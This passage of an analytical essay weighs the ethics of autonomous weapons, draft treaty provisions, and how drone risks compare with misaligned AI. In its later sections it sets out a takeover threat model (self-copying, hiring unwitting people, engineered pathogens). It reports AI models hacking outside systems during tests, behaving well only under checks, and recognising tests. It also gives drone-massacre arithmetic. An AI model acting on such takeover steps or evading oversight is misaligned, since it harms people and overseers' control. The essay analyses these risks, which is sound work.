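The perfect drone kills nobody unlawfully, so there is no war crime to prosecute. Heyns still objects to it because nobody weighed the lives of the forty soldiers. He draws on Peter Asaro, an American philosopher, who argues that the laws of war implicitly allow killing only after a person has deliberated about it. People have no authority to kill without deliberating, so they can't delegate such authority to a machine. On this view, the forty killings are arbitrary and therefore violate the right to life.

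Heyns compares an autonomous weapon to a mandatory death penalty, such as a law that requires judges to sentence every convicted murderer to death. A judge who was free to choose would have given some of those prisoners the same sentence, but under the mandatory law nobody considers whether a particular prisoner should die. Likewise, whoever programs or launches an autonomous weapon decides about people in advance and in the abstract.

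He adds that the weapon treats its target as an object to destroy. Its software represents a soldier as a pattern of sensor data, and the soldier cannot appeal to anyone's mercy. When people fight, the law must allow a killing and someone must also think it is warranted. In December 1943 a German pilot, Franz Stigler, came upon a crippled American bomber. Shooting it down would have been lawful and would have qualified him for a Knight's Cross. The perfect drone would have destroyed the bomber, but Stigler escorted it to safety.

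Heyns accepts weapons under meaningful human control. He requires someone to deliberate about the attack at some level, but not to approve each shot. He would therefore reject the drone's day-long patrol but might accept a ten-minute attack on a trench that a commander had studied.

Heller's main answer is that a human does decide. An autonomous weapon follows a rule such as "fire if the camera image matches the database with a probability above 95%, otherwise keep searching". It no more decides to kill than a rifle does, and the people who wrote the rule and launched the weapon have decided to kill whoever fits it. This is a good answer to the claim that the machine is the killer, but it does not fully answer Heyns, who can agree that people decided and reply that they decided to kill a category of people. The disagreement is over whether such a decision shows enough respect for each person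 in the category.

### Artillery, landmines and a frightened conscript

If it doesn't, the same objection applies to many ordinary weapons. Artillery crews fire barrages into areas where they think the enemy is, without knowing who is there. A B-52 crew bombing from 25,000 feet doesn't see faces either. Heller cites the Mark 46 torpedo, in service since the 1960s, which attacks any submarine in range. He also cites American "signature strikes", in which drone crews attacked groups of unidentified men because their behaviour matched a pattern.

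Sparrow shifted his focus from responsibility to respect for the enemy in a later article, *Robots and respect*. A 2016 reply with the same title argues that the difference between autonomous weapons and accepted ones is an illusion.

A gunner who shells a wood knows where and when the shells will land and can stop if a white flag appears, whereas the commander of the day-long patrol doesn't know where or when any attack will happen. The ICRC argued similarly in 2018 that such a commander does not apply her intent to each specific attack. But this is a difference of degree, and the torpedo is closer to the patrol than to the shelling. A defender of the dignity argument could reply that barrages and signature strikes are disrespectful too, and that long use doesn't excuse them.

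Simpson and Müller argue that long use affects whether a weapon is disrespectful, because what counts as an insult depends partly on convention. They say that only someone with a romantic view of chivalry still finds artillery disrespectful, and they expect people to get used to robots in war, as shoppers got used to self-checkout tills. This explains why the horror might fade, but it doesn't show that it was mistaken, since people have also got used to degrading practices such as slavery.

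Landmines are an easier case for the critics, because many of them already condemn mines. Sparrow thinks anti-personnel mines are wrong partly because nobody takes responsibility for whom they kill. His position is consistent, but mines are also objectionable because they kill indiscriminately and can stay active for decades after a war. A mine that recognised soldiers and switched itself off after a week would be a great improvement, although the dignity objection would apply to it equally.

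Heyns's argument is harder to defend when the comparison is with a human soldier. Suppose a frightened nineteen-year-old conscript sees movement in a doorway and fires at once, killing an enemy soldier without weighing anyone's life. Heller argues that few soldiers in a firefight weigh lives, because most simply want to survive. He also quotes a drone pilot, who was in no danger, comparing his work to a video game.

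Heyns replies that people at least might show mercy, while machines never can. Schwarz and Renic (2025), as quoted by Heller, make the related objection in *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason* that machines "lack a conception of the value of life". Heller (2025), in *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, answers that they never explain why this would make war more violent. The emotions that allow mercy also allow revenge, and a machine would not shoot a man because of his race. For every soldier who shows mercy, as Stigler did, there may be many who kill out of panic or hatred, and nobody knows the ratio. If the argument for human soldiers depends on that ratio, it becomes an argument about how many people die, which Heyns wanted to avoid.

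He could still argue that the possibility of mercy matters even if it saves nobody. Heller admits that he can't refute such a claim, because one either accepts the premise or doesn't. But if human soldiers kill more civilians than machines would, acting on that claim means more civilians die. Alex Leveringhaus, a political philosopher, says he could still oppose a technologically perfect killer robot. Sparrow is less strict and accepts that fewer civilian deaths would make a strong case for using the weapons.

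Dignity might also require less than Heyns thinks. *Lethal autonomous weapon systems and respect for human dignity* proposes a basic standard for attacks in a just war. They must be militarily necessary, distinguish combatants from others, not target noncombatants, and minimise incidental harm to them. A machine could meet this standard by acting as a responsible soldier would. The perfect drone would meet it if its attacks were necessary, so anyone who still objects must think that the attacker's state of mind also matters.

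### Acting for the right reasons

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015) give an argument of this kind in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*. They object that even a machine that always did the right thing would not do it for the right reasons. They also doubt that anyone can turn moral judgement into rules for a machine to follow, but the example of the perfect drone sets that doubt aside.

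In one thought experiment, a racist who hates the people of a neighbouring country joins the army when that country invades. He happily kills enemy soldiers, always within the laws of war. In another, a sociopathic soldier feels neither hatred nor pleasure. He follows the rules, but he doesn't see the harm a bullet will do to someone as a reason not to fire it. Most people would be uneasy about an army of such men, even if it fought lawfully. An autonomous weapon resembles the sociopath because it can't treat the value of a life as a reason to act or to hold back.

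Part of the unease may come from doubting that the sociopath would follow the rules when nobody was watching. If he were certain to follow them, the objection to him would be weaker, though it probably wouldn't disappear. Motives also matter little in law, so a soldier who lawfully shoots an enemy he hates has committed no crime.

Bullets have no reasons either, and people don't object to them on that ground. Purves and colleagues reply that an autonomous weapon is different because its purpose is to decide who should live or die. Heller would say again that only people make those decisions, so their reasons are the ones that count, and the commander may have excellent reasons for sending the drone. The argument about reasons is therefore much stronger against a machine that deliberates than against one that matches images to a profile.

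The objection to letting machines decide to kill might also seem to rule out driverless cars, which sometimes have to choose whom to hit. Heyns distinguishes cars from weapons by their purpose, since designers build cars to avoid hurting people and weapons to hurt them. According to Semler (2025), Purves and colleagues think moral judgement requires conscious experience. Their objection might then not apply to a conscious machine, but an army that used one would face Sparrow's problem of sending a new kind of soldier to die.

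Purves and colleagues don't think their objection to autonomous weapons is decisive. They write that an expected drop in civilian casualties from 10,000 to 1,000 might well outweigh it. Unlike Heyns, they would permit the perfect drone if it saved enough lives.

### Which objections apply only to weapons aimed at people

A ship's gun that destroys an incoming missile kills nobody, so no life has to be weighed and no killing has to be justified. Someone must still be held responsible if the gun hits an airliner. Weapons that target tanks are a less clear case, because the target profile describes a vehicle but the crew inside it die.

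| Objection | Uncrewed missile as target | Crewed tank as target | Person as target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody is answerable | Only if the weapon kills someone by mistake | Yes | Yes |
| The target becomes an object | No | Disputed | Yes |
| The machine has no moral reasons | No | Yes | Yes |

Only the claim that the weapon reduces a person to a sensor pattern is specific to weapons aimed at people. Heyns limits his argument to force against human beings. Article 36's *Targeting people* (2019) argues for prohibiting autonomous weapons that target people, but stresses that this would not address every concern about such weapons. The ICRC also wants this ban.

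The tank crew show why the line is hard to draw on moral grounds. The software classifies the tank and doesn't profile the three men inside, but they still die without anyone having considered them. Heyns says that people who die incidentally are even more clearly treated as objects than those the weapon aims at. By that reasoning, a drone that targets tanks by itself is open to much the same objection as one that targets soldiers. The better reasons for treating them differently are practical. A soldier is much easier to mistake for a shepherd than a tank is, and civilians don't usually ride in tanks.

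## Whether autonomous weapons are more dangerous than misaligned AI

A drone that never misidentifies a target spares civilians only because its owners want it to. If they gave it a target profile that included civilians, it would kill them just as reliably. The danger comes from people misusing a weapon that works as they intend. Misaligned AI, by contrast, is dangerous because it pursues goals that its developers and users did not intend, so even well-intentioned instructions may not make it safe.

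A drone that mistakes an ambulance for an army truck has misclassified an image. It isn't misaligned in this sense, because it has no aim of its own that killing the patients would serve. A misaligned system might fully understand what its developers want and work against it.

Reducing the risk from misaligned AI can increase the risk from autonomous weapons, and vice versa. If engineers learned to make AI do exactly what its user wants, misalignment would largely disappear, but a dictator's drones would become more dependable. Engineers could instead train a weapon to refuse unlawful orders. That would hinder the dictator, but the weapon would sometimes disobey its commander, and it might misapply the law.

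### Killing that grows with the number of drones

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, has argued for years that autonomous weapons will become weapons of mass destruction. Somebody has to fire each rifle and fly each piloted drone, so the number of people an army can kill in a day depends partly on how many soldiers it has. Once weapons can find their own targets, a few people can launch as many as they can buy. The 1994 Rwandan genocide killed at least half a million people, mostly with simple weapons, but its organisers needed a vast number of ordinary people to take part.

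The Future of Life Institute's *10 reasons why autonomous weapons must be stopped* adds that these weapons need no costly or rare materials, so they will spread once major powers mass-produce them. A nuclear weapon, by contrast, needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which few states can make.

Rough arithmetic helps to test Russell's argument. A small folding drone weighs about 250 grams and takes up about two-thirds of a litre. A 40-foot shipping container could hold roughly 100,000 of them, which would weigh 25 tonnes, close to the container's weight limit. If 40% of the drones each killed one person, near the hit rate of Jajcay's team in Ukraine, 40,000 people would die. Flying the same 100,000 sorties in a day with piloted drones would take 10,000 pilots, each making ten flights.

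Several things would reduce that number. A drone this small flies for about half an hour and can cover perhaps 15 to 20 kilometres, or less if it has to search, so someone would have to bring the drones close to the city. That is possible, since Ukraine hid drones in trucks near Russian airfields for Operation Spiderweb, but it gives police and intelligence services a chance to notice. A small drone also carries too little explosive to get through a wall, so the hit rate would fall sharply once people went indoors, and the drones could not wait for them to come out.

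The supply of drones is a weaker limit. At an assumed $500 each, 100,000 drones would cost $50 million, which almost any state could afford. Building and testing them in secret would be harder than paying for them, especially for a terrorist group.

The death toll would depend most on defences. Jamming radio links does little against drones that don't use them, but guns, nets and interceptor drones still work. If only 10% of the drones reached their targets, as RUSI estimated for Ukraine's long-range drones, the container would kill at most 10,000 people. Few cities far from a war have such defences, though, so the higher figure is more relevant to a surprise attack.

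Killing everyone on Earth with drones is not realistic. At a 40% success rate, it would take 20 billion drones to kill eight billion people. They would cost $10 trillion and fill 200,000 containers, and most survivors would have taken shelter long before the last container arrived. Russell's argument holds for the massacre of a town or an ethnic minority, but not for human extinction.

A government could also use the weapons to target particular people, for example by loading them with photographs of everyone at a protest. Bombs can't do that, and soldiers might refuse. The software would misidentify many people, but a government planning a massacre might not care.

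### Escalation by accident

Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who writes about military AI, worries more about unintended failures. He compares them to a runaway gun, a defective machine gun that keeps firing after the gunner releases the trigger (as retold in Common Dreams, 2021). The gunner can stop it by breaking the link that feeds in the ammunition. If an autonomous weapon has a faulty target profile, there may be nobody near enough to stop it.

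The problem is worse when two automatic systems react to each other. Scharre compares this to the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when trading algorithms helped push the Dow Jones index down by almost 1,000 points within minutes. The index recovered most of the loss soon afterwards. Stock exchanges have since improved the mechanisms that halt trading automatically, but no equivalent authority could halt two hostile armies.

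Suppose that one side launches ten strikes by mistake, and that each side's system then answers every strike it receives with r strikes of its own:

strikes in the nth reply = 10 × rⁿ

If r is 0.8, the tenth reply is a single strike and the whole exchange comes to about 50 strikes, but if r is 1.5, the tenth reply alone is 577 strikes. At 30 seconds per reply, the tenth reply comes after five minutes. If officers take an hour to review each reply, it comes after ten hours, which gives the two presidents time to speak by telephone.

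No real exchange could follow this curve for long, because launchers run out of missiles and crews have to reload them. Distance also slows an exchange, since a drone flying at 150 kilometres an hour needs 20 minutes to cover 50 kilometres. Only missiles, guns and jammers that are already close together could react within seconds, and they would soon use up what they had there. Such an exchange could kill hundreds of people, but it would become a catastrophe only if leaders misread what had happened and decided to fight a larger war.

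The US National Security Commission on AI warned of escalation through "machines or humans misperceiving signals or actions", in a passage quoted by the Future of Life Institute. It also expected AI to leave less time for calming a crisis. The most dangerous mistake might be a small one. If an autonomous weapon such as the Harpy destroyed a radar that gives warning of nuclear attack, the country that owned it might conclude that such an attack was coming. Its leaders could then decide to launch nuclear weapons, which could kill millions of people.

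Machines might also make some crises easier to end, because losing a machine is less painful than losing a crew. In June 2019 Iran shot down an unmanned American surveillance drone. President Trump called off a retaliatory strike and said killing an estimated 150 people would have been disproportionate. It is hard to say which effect is larger.

Heller is most persuaded by a related worry, that war would become easier to start. *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (2024) argues that an aggressor's own casualties keep endless war from being politically feasible. Bogosian, who argues against putting effort into opposing these weapons, replies that a remotely controlled vehicle also keeps its crew out of danger. He is right, so the worry applies to drones in general, and autonomy adds to it only when an army runs short of pilots or radio links.

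### Taking power without soldiers

People who want to seize power illegally have always needed many others to obey them. In August 1991, the leaders of a coup in Moscow wanted commandos to storm the Russian parliament building. The commandos refused, and the coup collapsed within days.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could remove this protection. A head of state could replace soldiers who might refuse his orders with AI systems loyal to him personally. Someone who helps build the systems could give them a loyalty that nobody else detects. Or a small group could have sole access to AI that is much better than anyone else's at planning, hacking and designing weapons. Davidson discusses the paper in episode 46 of the podcast AXRP (2025).

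Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has a similar fear. He warned in March 2026 that one person might command an army of 10 million drones without the human judgement that soldiers bring, according to Business Today's *Misused AI could let a single leader control a 10-million drone army* (2026). Anthropic has clashed with the Pentagon over autonomous weapons, but The Decoder reports that Amodei sees legitimate uses for them in defending democracies, and that his main concern is too few "fingers on the button".

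A drone army has to be able to control a country after the first day. A traditional rule of thumb for fighting an insurgency is 20 troops for every 1,000 inhabitants, which comes to a million soldiers in a country of 50 million people. Suppose a dictator has a million small drones instead, and each flies for half an hour and then charges for an hour and a half. About 250,000 could be in the air at any time, or one for every 200 people. If one technician can look after 100 drones, the dictator needs 10,000 technicians, who are much easier to pay and watch than a million soldiers.

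Drones can break up a crowd, but they can't search a flat or run a tax office. They also need electricity, spare parts and ammunition, so strikes by power workers and factory workers could still bring down a regime that seized power with drones. Striking takes more courage with armed drones overhead, and the workers would lose their leverage if AI and robots could do their jobs too. For now, these limits make a drone coup much harder than one would expect from the number of drones, but they will weaken as AI takes over other kinds of work.

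The rest of the armed forces may also have drones and may fight back, so it matters who controls the drones. Ten million drones under twenty commanders, each of whom can refuse an order, are much less useful to a usurper than ten million under one commander.

Autonomy matters more here than it does for the worry about frequent wars, because a fleet of remotely piloted drones needs thousands of pilots, who can refuse to fire on a crowd just as soldiers can.

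### How an AI could cause extinction without an arsenal

The argument about misaligned AI does not depend on anyone building weapons for it. It usually goes as follows:

1. Developers build AI systems that are much better than people at planning, hacking, persuasion and science.
2. Training rewards behaviour that looks good to the developers. It can therefore produce a system that has other goals and behaves well only while someone is checking.
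3. Almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources, and with nobody able to switch the system off. Such a system therefore has a reason to take control from people.
4. The system is capable enough to succeed, and people either die or never regain control.

A misaligned system without weapons could start by copying itself to other computers, then steal or earn money and pay people who didn't know whom they were working for. Engineered disease is a common example of what it might do next, because a pathogen multiplies by itself, whereas a small drone kills one person at most. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), Amodei wrote in January 2026 that, without safeguards, models were probably approaching the point where they could help someone with a general science education make a biological weapon. He was writing about human misuse, but his claim suggests that a lack of knowledge would not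 hold back a misaligned system for long.

Physical limits apply to misaligned AI too. AI runs in data centres, which need electricity, cooling and chips from a supply chain that employs millions of people. A system that killed everyone would soon lose its power supply unless robots could already do this work. A pathogen might also miss people on remote islands or in sealed shelters. Overcoming these obstacles would take time, and people might notice the attempt.

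But the limits on misaligned AI are less reassuring than those on drones. A drone's battery lasts half an hour, while a very capable AI system could plan around an obstacle or wait until it had gone. Critics are suspicious of this argument because its supporters can answer every objection by assuming a more capable machine. They have a point about the details of any particular scenario, but the general claim that people could lose control to something much more capable than themselves doesn't depend on those details. It does depend heavily on the first two steps.

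### Evidence from 2026

AI systems have already acted against their developers' wishes, though on a small scale. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests of hacking ability. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet.

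Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet and found three of the four cases, or roughly one in 47,000. It later widened the search to 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

How much these cases reveal about the models' goals is debatable. A system that believes it is in a simulation may not think it is harming anyone. In a letter to Congress, Anthropic called the incidents "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", but it later backed away from the letter, according to a list of criticisms in Mowshowitz (2026), *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to poor security, the models' motivated reasoning and their willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. In a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute,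 Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet after the testers had deliberately given it access, so a configuration error can't explain that case.

Other companies have had similar trouble. In July, an OpenAI agent hacked the AI company Hugging Face during testing. In August, OpenAI announced that it would slow model development while it overhauled its systems, as X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026) reports.

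None of this is close to a takeover. In early 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined whether the most capable internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of AI agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* concludes that the agents could plausibly have started small rogue deployments, but could not have made them very hard to shut down. METR expected that to change substantially within months. Companies could withdraw without anyone announcing it, so the report may not give a full picture of the industry.

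In August, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk that a model with access to an organisation's systems would tamper with them. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that the estimate went from "very low" to "low" because of the security incidents. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that severe misalignment affecting all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. But it lists reasons this could be wrong, for example that models may recognise tests more often than the company thinks.

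METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that argument in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed that the risk of catastrophe was probably low, mainly because they judged the models not capable enough to cause one, and put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

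The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but removed nothing from it. The review's conclusion is reassuring about the models of July 2026 and rather worrying about later ones, because limited capability is a safeguard and AI companies are working hard to make their models more capable. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from automated AI research was also low, but found it plausible that the July models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for such research.

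In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, similarly distinguishes current language models, most of which he thinks are pretty well aligned, from future ones, about which he remains very worried. The good behaviour of current models is some evidence about future ones, but only if the methods that produced it keep working on systems that are better at deceiving their testers.

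### Comparing the two dangers

| | Obedient weapons used badly | Misaligned AI |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | Some misuse is almost certain; a catastrophe is less likely | Small incidents have happened; experts disagree widely about a catastrophe |
| Timing | Most of the technology exists now | Needs more capable systems, perhaps within a few years |
| Worst case | A massacre, a lasting dictatorship or a nuclear war | Human extinction |
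| Reversibility | Attacks end when the drones run out; a dictatorship might not | Probably none after a takeover |
| Understanding | Engineers know how the weapons work, but not how often leaders will misuse them | No settled way to measure the danger |

The first row is hard to fill in with numbers because of the last one. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, calls the science of losing control of AI "nascent". She points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a system might try to seize control, and that training may have just taught models to do well on the tests. Weapons are easier to study because engineers can measure a drone's range and hit rate, although those measurements can't predict whether a president will order a massacre.

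The worst cases differ so much in size that the ranking can depend on tiny probabilities. Suppose, using invented numbers, that autonomous weapons have a 20% chance of one day killing 100,000 people in a massacre, or 20,000 expected deaths. Misaligned AI that killed all eight billion people would cause as many expected deaths at a probability of one in 400,000. If the weapons also have a 1% chance of setting off a nuclear war that kills a billion people, that adds 10 million expected deaths, and misalignment would need a probability of about one in 800 to match the total. Many people who think seriously about misalignment would put its probability well above that, and many sceptics would put it far below.

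Extinction carries even more weight for someone who also counts the people who would never be born. A lasting dictatorship is hard to rank by lives lost, since most of its victims would survive and live badly.

### Who puts which danger first

People who worry more about the weapons point out that drones are already killing people. Russell's massacre scenario requires only cheap aircraft, recognition software and someone willing to give the order, all of which exist, while the argument about misalignment depends on a system that nobody has built yet, with goals that nobody has observed. Palmer Luckey, the founder of Anduril, says he worries far more about "evil people with mediocre advances in technology" than about AI wiping everyone out, according to Mind Matters' *Autonomous AI War Technology Delivers Killer Robots* (2025). Luckey sells AI weapons and was defending them, but campaigners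 could cite the same worry as a reason to restrict them.

The argument that autonomous weapons are more dangerous than misaligned AI is strong when it concerns massacres but weaker when it relies on present harm. A person chose the target in most drone attacks in Ukraine, and there is still little evidence of weapons killing people entirely by themselves. The harm drones do today therefore doesn't show how much more harm autonomy will cause. A coup carried out with drones is also speculative, and the advances in AI that make it more likely make misalignment more dangerous too.

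People who consider misaligned AI the greater danger point to the worst case and to how little anyone could do afterwards. Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in 2026 to join METR. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026), he writes that people may share the world with AI agents smarter than any human within a couple of years, and that "humanity may not survive this transition". Other countries can build defences and change their laws after a massacre, but a world that has lost control to a hostile AI may be unable to recover.

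His timetable is a forecast, and the incidents he cites are far less serious than extinction. But the argument relies less on speculation than it did two years ago, when critics could fairly say that no AI system had broken into another company's computers against its developers' wishes. Several have since done so.

Others refuse to rank the dangers. If nobody can say whether the probability of an AI takeover is one in ten or one in 10,000, multiplying it by eight billion people gives an expected death toll that could be wrong by a factor of a thousand. They can also object that the two categories overlap. Amodei has imagined "millions or billions" of armed drones under the local control of powerful AI, with an even more powerful AI coordinating them around the world. If that army killed a million people, it might be hard to establish whether its owner or the coordinating AI had decided to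 kill them.

The refusal is reasonable when it comes to numbers, but less convincing when it comes to the scale of possible harm, because a container of drones can't kill everyone and a sufficiently capable misaligned AI perhaps could. On the evidence so far, autonomous weapons are the more certain danger, though misalignment has the worse possible outcome.

### How the dangers combine

Autonomous weapons would give a misaligned AI a means of force that it would otherwise have to build or persuade people to use. If a takeover required four independent steps, each with a 30% chance of success, and one of them was getting weapons, the AI would have a 0.8% chance of completing all four. If armies had already connected a large fleet to software that the AI could reach, only three steps would remain, and the chance would rise to 2.7%.

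How much a weapon adds to this danger depends on its design. A Harpy is of little use to a misaligned AI, since it attacks only radars and a person has to launch it. A networked fleet that receives software updates over the air is far more useful, because an intruder could change every drone's target profile at once through the system engineers use to fix faults. The concern is more than theoretical. In the 2026 incidents, AI systems broke into computers that their developers had not meant them to touch.

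Military competition can also shorten testing. If one army tests new targeting software for a year and its enemy tests for a month, the enemy may have used eleven versions by the time the first army has one. Ukraine and Russia change their camouflage, decoys and jamming so often that software can be out of date before a long test ends. Benton similarly complains that the consequences of falling behind push each AI company to spend too little on safety. A government that believes its survival depends on better AI will find it even harder to wait for tests to finish.

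Secrecy makes this worse. METR could examine the four companies' models because the companies agreed, and it still had to negotiate what it could publish. A defence ministry would probably give outsiders much less access to a model that chooses targets. If such a model behaved strangely in testing, researchers elsewhere might never hear about it.

A coup could also lead to a takeover by AI. A leader who replaces his generals with AI systems removes the people who could have stopped either him or the AI. He can't easily check whether the AI is loyal to him. The methods that hide an AI's loyalty to a person might also hide a goal that no one intended, and he would find out only after the system had control of the weapons.

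### The next hour of work

Even if misaligned AI is the greater danger, someone with an hour to spare may do more good by working on weapons. The value of the hour depends on how much it changes:

value of an hour = expected harm × share of that harm the hour prevents

Suppose that misalignment carries 100 times the expected harm of autonomous weapons. A diplomat who has spent ten years in the Geneva talks knows the delegations but can't train a neural network, so the share of the harm she could prevent might be a thousand times larger for weapons than for misalignment. An hour of her work would then prevent ten times as much harm if she spent it on weapons. A machine learning researcher would probably prevent more harm by working on misalignment.

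It also matters how many people are already working on a problem and whether their efforts will succeed. Bogosian thinks there is no clear case that robotic weapons would increase total casualties, and that opponents need one before they ask others to join them. This is a fair objection to the general claim that the weapons make war bloodier. It is a weaker answer to the concern that a few people could use them for massacres and coups, even if ordinary battles became less deadly.

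Some people who work on AI safety see the weapons talks as practice for agreements on more powerful AI. Both involve rival governments, secret research and systems whose behaviour is hard to predict. If states can't agree to limit how long a drone may search for targets, they will struggle to agree on when to stop training a dangerous model. Sceptics reply that the first dangerous system may well come from a private company, which a weapons treaty would not bind, and that a weak treaty could use up the goodwill needed for a better one.

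A few kinds of work help against both dangers. For example, if engineers design a drone fleet so that it can't be updated without approval from several officers in different commands, it is harder for a general to use the fleet in a coup and for an AI that has stolen one officer's password to take control of it.

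## What a treaty would restrict, and whether it could work

The most widely discussed proposal for a treaty on autonomous weapons, which diplomats call the two-tier approach, would prohibit those that carry an unacceptable risk of unlawful attacks and restrict how armies develop and use the rest. The ICRC would prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people directly. For the others, it wants limits on the types of target, the area and duration of an operation, and the situations and scale of use.

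The September 2026 report has the same outline, with prohibitions in paragraphs 31 to 34 and practical measures of control in paragraph 36. According to a United Nations transcript, Switzerland made the two-tier approach one of its criteria for accepting the text. The report is not binding, and in November the CCW's review conference agreed only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", according to *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026).

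### The prohibitions in paragraphs 31 to 34

The descriptions below follow the December 2025 draft from the GGE on LAWS, with later changes where delegates explained them.

Paragraph 31 covers weapons that no army may use anywhere, because they inherently cause unnecessary suffering, are inherently indiscriminate, or can't be used lawfully for some other reason. An autonomous drone whose warhead scatters plastic fragments that surgeons can't find on an X-ray would fall into the first category. The paragraph probably rules out very few weapons, because almost any weapon is lawful somewhere. A drone that attacks every vehicle it sees would endanger civilians in a town, but its owner could claim it was meant only for tank columns in an empty desert.

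Paragraph 32 prohibits using an autonomous weapon if its effects in an attack cannot be "anticipated and limited" as the laws of war require in those circumstances. How much this prohibits depends largely on what a commander has to anticipate. If he sends the four-bomb drone from the earlier example over a town, he can anticipate that it will make at most four strikes somewhere in its search area. The paragraph permits the mission if that is enough, but not if he must also anticipate who is likely to be near each strike. The ICRC read the paragraph together with a separate requirement that the weapons be predictable and reliable. The group dropped that requirement, which makes the looser reading easier to defend.

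Under paragraph 33, nobody may direct an autonomous weapon at civilians or civilian objects. If a drone attacks a farmer it has misidentified as a soldier, its user would not normally have breached this rule, because nobody directed the drone at civilians. The user may, however, have failed to take the required precautions.

Paragraph 34 was once the most ambitious of the four. Its equivalent in the December draft barred states from making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring autonomous weapons that nobody could use lawfully. States could keep a minimum number for training and developing countermeasures, but had to destroy these once they no longer needed them.

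On 2 September, Ukraine asked whether paragraph 34 was meant to be an absolute ban like those in the treaties on weapons of mass destruction. If so, it wanted the same wording as those treaties, according to a United Nations transcript. If not, it thought the group was creating a new standard of uncertain scope. Robert in den Bosch, the chair, deleted the paragraph the next day. Some delegations would not accept "shall" because it sounded like treaty language, and he feared that "should" would weaken duties states already had. Austria and Brazil regretted the deletion, and Armenia regretted that the text did not mention the risk of exported weapons ending up in the wrong hands. The next paragraph, a general requirement that any use comply with the law, was renumbered 34.

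The group's text restricts the use of these weapons but leaves states free to build and sell them. Even the restrictions on use may not be new. According to a United Nations transcript, Türkiye said it understood the "must" provisions to reflect only obligations each state already has. Human Rights Watch still considered the text a sufficient basis for negotiations.

### The two provisions the Red Cross wants to add

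The ICRC wants additions to the text so that it does more than restate existing law. One would prohibit developing or using autonomous weapons that are "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", or whose target profile represents people. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which these weapons would not pose a significant risk of unlawful attacks, including on soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. It also expects the weapons to spread to police forces, which are allowed to use force only as a last resort, and to armed groups and criminals.

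A heavily guarded border strip is perhaps the best counterexample, because a gun that fires at anyone crossing it seems unlikely to hit the wrong person if civilians never enter. But North Korean soldiers have defected to the South by walking across such a strip, and a gun that recognises human shapes would have killed them.

The other addition would restore the dropped rule limiting targets to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and military radars. The law also lets armies attack objects that become military through their location, intended purpose or current use. A bridge on a supply route can be a target because of where it is, and a civilian bus can be one while it is carrying soldiers.

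The bus shows why the ICRC treats these groups differently. Suppose an operator loads a bus's profile into a drone at noon, because the bus is carrying soldiers. The soldiers get off at one o'clock and schoolchildren get on. When the drone finds the bus at two, the software matches it correctly and attacks what is now a civilian object. A tank would still be a military objective at two, but its crew might be trying to surrender, or a hospital might be next door. The restriction therefore reduces the risk of an unlawful attack without removing it.

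The table applies the wording of both versions to six weapons.

| Weapon and target | September 2026 report | With the ICRC's additions |
|---|---|---|
| Ship's gun against missiles | Permitted within limits | Permitted within limits |
| Interceptor against attack drones | Permitted within limits | Permitted within limits |
| Drone tracking a tank that its pilot marked | Outside paragraph 25 | Outside paragraph 25 |
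| Drone that finds tanks by itself | Permitted if it satisfies paragraph 32 | Permitted if it satisfies paragraph 32 |
| Drone that finds civilian vans carrying shells | Permitted if it satisfies paragraph 32 | Prohibited |
| Drone that finds soldiers on foot | Permitted if it satisfies paragraph 32 | Prohibited |

### Whether existing law is enough

The case for new law needs three premises:

1. Autonomous weapons raise problems that existing law does not settle.
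2. Specific rules would change what armies and manufacturers do.
3. The protection gained would be worth the military cost.

Russia rejects the first premise. According to a United Nations transcript, it told delegates on 8 September that existing law applies fully and that the weapons already have big advantages for reducing harm. Arkin makes a similar argument, but on the condition that the machines are proven first. The United States was more cautious, and wanted more time to work out how existing rules apply to these weapons and when a modified weapon needs a new legal review. It also proposed that states voluntarily tell one another about their practice.

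If governments need years to work out how the law applies, the law is not very clear now. The ICRC and Sari disagree about whether a commander must be satisfied before launch that every strike will be lawful. Two armies could therefore send the same drone over the same town for six hours and disagree about whether the mission is lawful or a crime. Austria fears a "myriad of national approaches" for this reason. But unclear law doesn't by itself require a treaty. Governments could instead agree on an interpretation or publish a manual, either of which would be easier to change than a treaty as the technology changes.

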